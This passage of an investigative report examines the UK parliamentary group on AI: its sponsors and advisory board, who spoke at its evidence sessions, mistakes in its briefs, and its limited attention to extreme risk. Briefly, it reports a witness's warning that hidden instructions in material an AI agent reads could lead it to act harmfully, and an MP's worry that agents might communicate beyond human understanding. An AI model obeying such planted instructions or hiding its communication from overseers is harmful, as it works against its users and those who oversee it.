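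**David Leslie** of Queen Mary University of London has been on the board for the same period as Anderljung. The brochures list him as director of ethics and responsible innovation research. His field is close to the subject of the group's January 2025 session on AI in government, which covered where to draw the line between human and automated decisions. Queen Mary was a declared payer in 2024–2025, so the board's ethics specialist also came from a sponsoring organisation.

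**Oliver Ritchie**, UK policy lead at the Future of Life Institute, first appears in the June 2026 brochure. **James Marshall**, director of the University of Sheffield's Centre for Machine Intelligence, first appears in November 2025. The university expects its delegation to give expert evidence to MPs and peers. That role is separate from sitting on the board, whose members comment on the programme. The group invites speakers to its evidence meetings.

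## Who gave evidence on AI risk and regulation

Most speakers at APPG AI's recent sessions on risk and regulation came from companies. They talked much more about privacy, public services and adoption than about the extreme risks of advanced AI.

### From programme to brief

The group's programme sets out the date, subject and questions for an evidence meeting. For its session on AI in government, APPG AI asked what ethical limits should guide the use of AI in decisions on welfare and public health. The programme can change, as it did for the 2025 topics.

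Meetings last 90 minutes to two hours. Each invited speaker has a few minutes for a prepared statement, and MPs and peers then ask questions. More than 70 people attended the January 2025 session, although the caption to APPG AI's group photograph names only four parliamentarians.

Big Innovation Centre then publishes the findings, recommendations and edited statements in what it calls a Parliamentary Brief, though Parliament has no part in it. Even speakers can mistake the group's status, and one addressed the January 2026 meeting as "this committee".

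The group described two of these edited summaries as a "creative transcript", and the briefs contain mistakes that matter to anyone quoting them:

- In February 2024, a speaker from BT wanted AI companies' safety commitments to become mandatory. The summary printed beside the speech has them becoming mandatory "for regulators".
- In January 2026, a Cambridge professor apparently called a type of AI system a "genie". The transcript has "Genius" in several places, and the secretariat's summary presents "GENIUS" as the name of the concept.
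- APPG AI's *AI in Finance and Insurance* (2026) dates the same meeting to both 10 and 20 October 2025. The 20th is more likely, because the meeting was on a Monday.

A reader who wants to quote a speaker should check the recording or find a second account.

### The White Paper session, February 2024

In its 2023 White Paper on AI, the government proposed leaving regulation to existing regulators, who would apply common principles in their own sectors. APPG AI's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) records the group's discussion of the paper that June with four speakers, from bodies including Deloitte and the trade association techUK. The government published its response to the consultation on 6 February 2024, and the technology minister, Saqib Bhatti, discussed it with the group on 26 February.

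APPG AI's *Feedback on the Government Response to the White Paper Consultation* (2024) reports that Bhatti defended the sector-by-sector approach. The government was giving regulators £10 million to improve their AI expertise and wanted their plans by the end of April. It relied on companies to volunteer the most capable models for testing by its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Bhatti accepted that binding rules would eventually be necessary.

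Zoe Webster, BT's AI director, asked the government to make the commitments from the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety mandatory, and to require companies in all sectors to report AI incidents. BT had found that suppliers struggled to answer basic questions about the AI they were selling, and Webster expected smaller buyers to have even more trouble getting answers.

Yatin Mahandru of the IT services company Cognizant doubted that publicly funded regulators could keep pace with companies that could outspend them. Mahandru also wanted the government to speed up adoption by using AI in its own services.

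Webster's position is notable because BT would have had to comply with some of these rules. BT would also have benefited by learning more about the AI it buys from other companies.

### Public services, privacy and defence in 2025

The session on AI in government on 20 January 2025 had six speakers:

- Jon Atkin, chief executive of Favom, a small technology company;
- Rachel Astall, chief customer officer at Beam;
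- Morgan Rees, a vice-president at Capgemini;
- Cosmina Dorobantu of the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford;
- David Fearne, Cognizant's global director of generative AI;
- Colonel Hugh Eaton of the Ministry of Defence.

Atkin argued that public bodies buy from familiar brands and have complicated procurement rules that shut out smaller firms. His company had an interest in this argument because a sister company runs a procurement framework for small technology firms. He also criticised "black box marketing", which promotes AI for its power while revealing little about how it works.

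APPG AI drew up ten sets of action points from the session without attributing them to individual speakers. One set covers procurement reform along the lines Atkin wanted. Others include regular audits for bias, explainable AI in public services, and a rule that AI should not make final decisions on welfare or human rights. The group also recommended investing in automating passport applications and checks on eligibility for benefits. Automating benefits checks could conflict with the rule on final decisions, since a check can settle whether someone gets any money. The action points do not define the boundary between an administrative check and a final decision.

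In March the group held two meetings on security and privacy. APPG AI's *AI, Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025) lists speakers from the BBC, AstraZeneca, Airbus Protect, Uptitude and Plexal on 10 March. Three days later, the group met with IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025) lists privacy executives from BT, GE HealthCare and ZoomInfo among the speakers.

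Privacy was also the subject of a breakfast on the Commons terrace on 5 June, held with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. (The introduction to APPG AI's brief gives 12 May, the planned date of a different session, but the event details give 5 June.) The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, used it to launch the ICO's strategy on AI and biometrics. He promised a statutory code of practice for organisations that deploy AI, closer scrutiny of automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and oversight of police facial recognition. Four evidence givers followed:

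- **Lewis Keating**, Deloitte's UK lead on trustworthy AI, cited the firm's own research, in which only half of citizens trusted organisations to use AI responsibly. He argued that more transparency would increase both trust and adoption.
- **Tamara Quinn**, a lawyer at Osborne Clarke, spoke about AI that tailors its output to detailed personal profiles. It could improve medical treatment and tutoring, but others could use it to manipulate vulnerable people. Quinn wanted rules that reduced the harm without a heavy compliance burden.
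- **Amit Kumar**, Santander's head of data, privacy and AI risk, thought the existing privacy and banking rules were strong. He wanted regulators to apply them to particular uses of AI, and banks to set their own thresholds for accuracy.
- **Jonny Hoyle**, a social work leader at North Yorkshire Council, compared regulation to the brakes on a racing car, which make it safe to go fast. He described receiving boxes of badly redacted papers when he asked for his own care records, and thought AI could help people make sense of theirs.

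All four supported some regulation but differed on who should set the limits. Kumar would leave much to the banks, while Edwards was planning a code with statutory force.

APPG AI then took evidence on defence on 8 September. *AI in Military and Defence* (2025) lists six speakers, including an RAF officer, a King's College London professor and Dariusz Standerski of Poland's digital ministry. BCS, the professional body for computing, reports that Standerski warned about Europe's dependence on American technology companies and was more afraid of algorithms than of drones. Eaton also spoke again, this time listed under Boston Consulting Group as well as the Ministry of Defence.

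At the finance session in October, APPG AI asked universities to prioritise research on auditing AI, governing AI agents and the risks AI poses to whole systems.

### Yann LeCun and the question of an AI bill

The session of 26 January 2026 is the easiest to check because it has two published accounts. One is APPG AI's official brief. The other is *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note by CMS, a law firm with a seat on the advisory board.

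The best-known speaker was LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist about a month earlier. Much of the discussion was about AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal. Parliamentarians also asked whether Britain needed an AI bill. The official brief leaves out that question and the answers, so the last column below comes from CMS.

| Speaker | Main argument | Does the UK need an AI bill? |
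|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs and New York University | Governments outside the US and China should jointly support open AI platforms, so that a few companies do not control the information people receive | Yes, if it speeds up progress, for example on infrastructure; regulating the technology itself would be harmful |
| Viv Kendon, University of Strathclyde | Quantum computers may speed up some AI tasks but will not replace supercomputers; Britain should fund the science and store its own data | Too early; standards and methods of verification need work first |
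| Mihaela van der Schaar, University of Cambridge | The NHS should become a testbed for AI agents, with regulators monitoring systems as they learn instead of approving them once | Regulators must first understand the technology, and should copy neither the US nor the EU |
| Bob De Caux, IFS | High-impact agents need a named operator, auditable actions and incident reporting | No; a sector-based approach would be better |
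| Mark Taylor, Osborne Clarke | Privacy and copyright law should not unduly block synthetic data, which computers generate to resemble real records | No answer recorded |

In their recorded answers, none of the four witnesses supported a general law regulating AI. APPG AI reports "broad agreement" that regulation should focus on uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. This fairly describes LeCun's view and probably De Caux's, but Kendon and van der Schaar were more concerned with what regulators needed to learn first.

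LeCun told the meeting that systems that understand the physical world would replace today's language models. He had a commercial interest in this forecast, as he said his new company was trying to build such systems. He argued against regulating research because large companies can afford to comply and smaller ones can't, so strict rules would entrench the firms that already dominate.

The speakers disagreed more sharply about agents. Van der Schaar argued that well-designed agents make governance easier, because they can simulate a decision before taking it and leave a record for auditors. De Caux warned that hidden instructions in material an agent reads could lead it to take a harmful action. According to CMS, LeCun predicted that future systems would not be agentic models like today's, which he considered too difficult to control.

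APPG AI left that remark out of its brief, and the first of its five priorities is for Britain to lead the world in deploying AI agents. The group may have had good reasons to side with the other speakers, but someone who read only the brief would not know that its most prominent witness had doubts.

### The regulators' briefing and later sessions in 2026

APPG AI planned a breakfast briefing on consumers and AI with the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) for 18 June 2026. The forum brings together the ICO and the regulators for competition, financial conduct and communications. Its chief executive, Kate Jones, was to chair the panel.

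DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* confirms that the briefing took place, presumably on that date. Jones supported regulating AI sector by sector, with the forum keeping the regulators consistent. The main points in the forum's account include building safety and fairness into AI systems from the start and preparing for future risks as well as present harms.

The other sessions after January are harder to trace. Big Innovation Centre's *AI Growth Zones* lists the session planned for 9 March, but a search found no resulting brief. The programme also includes sessions on technology sovereignty, young people's views, Britain's international role, autonomous vehicles and welfare, but does not confirm that they took place.

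### How many speakers came from the board's organisations

Three of the four people who gave evidence at the June 2025 event worked for organisations on APPG AI's May 2025 advisory board list. The fourth worked for North Yorkshire Council, which is not on it. The list names colleagues of the three speakers as board members: Sulabh Soral of Deloitte, John Buyers of Osborne Clarke and Shaun O'Callaghan of Santander. According to her biography in the brief, Quinn sits on the board, but the list has only Buyers for Osborne Clarke. She may have attended as his delegate.

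In January 2025, three of the six witnesses came from organisations represented on APPG AI's advisory board. Favom, Capgemini and Cognizant are on the October 2024 board list, and Atkin himself represented Favom on the board. Dorobantu, who worked at the Alan Turing Institute, is a borderline case. The board list places David Leslie at Queen Mary University of London, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) shows that he also held a post at the Institute. Including Dorobantu would raise the count to four.

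The same check on three more sessions gives a more varied picture:

| Session | Speakers | From organisations on the board | Board list used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025, government | 6 | 3: Capgemini, Cognizant, Favom | October 2024 |
| 10 March 2025, cybersecurity | 5 | 1: Uptitude | October 2024 |
| 5 June 2025, privacy | 4 | 3: Deloitte, Osborne Clarke, Santander | May 2025 |
| 8 September 2025, defence | 6 | 0 | May 2025 |
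| 26 January 2026, horizon scanning | 5 | 2: IFS, Osborne Clarke | November 2025 |

That makes nine of 26 speakers, or about a third. The group held other sessions in this period, so the overall share could differ.

All six firms in the January and June 2025 counts were declared sponsors at the time, but this overlap does not show that sponsorship bought anyone a speaking place. A bank's head of AI risk is a sensible person to invite to an event on privacy, and a secretariat will naturally first invite people it already knows. The defence session had no speakers from board organisations, so sponsors evidently don't get a place at every meeting. GovAI, another sponsor, had no speaker at any of the five meetings.

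Stronger evidence would be a sponsorship contract that promised speaking slots, or a pattern of the group passing over equally qualified people from firms that did not pay.

### How much attention extreme risks received

GovAI's absence is most surprising in January 2026, when the planned questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) were close to its field. None of the five speakers addressed those questions in their prepared statements. No one from the AI Security Institute or a leading AI laboratory spoke at any of the five sessions, unless one counts LeCun, who had just left Meta.

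The parliamentarians raised the subject. According to CMS, an MP asked how Parliament could avoid being hoodwinked and protect the human race, and whether agents might communicate in ways people could not understand. Kendon thought communication standards could deal with this. Van der Schaar suggested that agents might be safer because they came from different companies. A peer pointed out that the Lords had debated superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) twice in three weeks.

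LeCun answered that worrying about superintelligence now was like worrying about turbojets in 1915. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so the comparison suggests a wait of decades. But LeCun also told the meeting that AI would change greatly within a few years and it was dangerous to extrapolate from current systems. If so, it is hard to be confident that superintelligence is far away. The case for acting early also depends on how long it takes to develop safety tests and pass laws, which he did not address in either account.

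APPG AI reports that "most speakers" considered AGI and superintelligence longer-term concerns. In the published statements and CMS's note, only LeCun takes this view, though others may have agreed in parts of the discussion that neither account includes. AGI and superintelligence are the subject of one of the brief's seven findings and none of its five priorities.

Extreme risks received even less attention in 2025. None of the speakers at the June event raised them, and the action points from January 2025 concern bias, transparency, procurement and security. The minister had come closer to the subject in February 2024, with remarks on testing the most capable models. The group lists AI safety among its key areas for 2026–2027, but none of the 14 evidence sessions planned for those years is mainly about the safety of advanced AI.

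### Whether any recommendation reached policy

No recommendation from these sessions can be clearly traced to a bill, a parliamentary debate or a government reply. In several cases where the group's advice resembles policy, the policy came first. Lord Clement-Jones introduced his bill on automated decisions by public bodies four months before similar safeguards were recommended at the January 2025 session. The ICO had already written its strategy when Edwards launched it at the group's breakfast.

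The February 2024 session had the best chance of a direct effect because a minister attended and had time on the agenda to respond. Yet De Caux was still asking for incident reporting almost two years after Webster asked for it.

The Lords returned to AI regulation on 4 June 2026, in a debate secured by Lord Holmes, whom Parallel Parliament lists as a former vice-chair of the group. The Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden argued that "Cross-sectoral regulation will come" and that the only question was when (Hansard, 2026). Her view conflicts with De Caux's advice to regulate by sector. Holmes's connection to the group is personal and does not show that the group's evidence led to the debate.

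Influence of this kind can leave no record, for example when an MP uses something from a meeting in a speech without naming the source. Searching Hansard and government consultation responses for the group's name would find the acknowledged cases. Finding the others would require comparing the wording of a brief with later speeches and amendments by the MPs and peers who attended.
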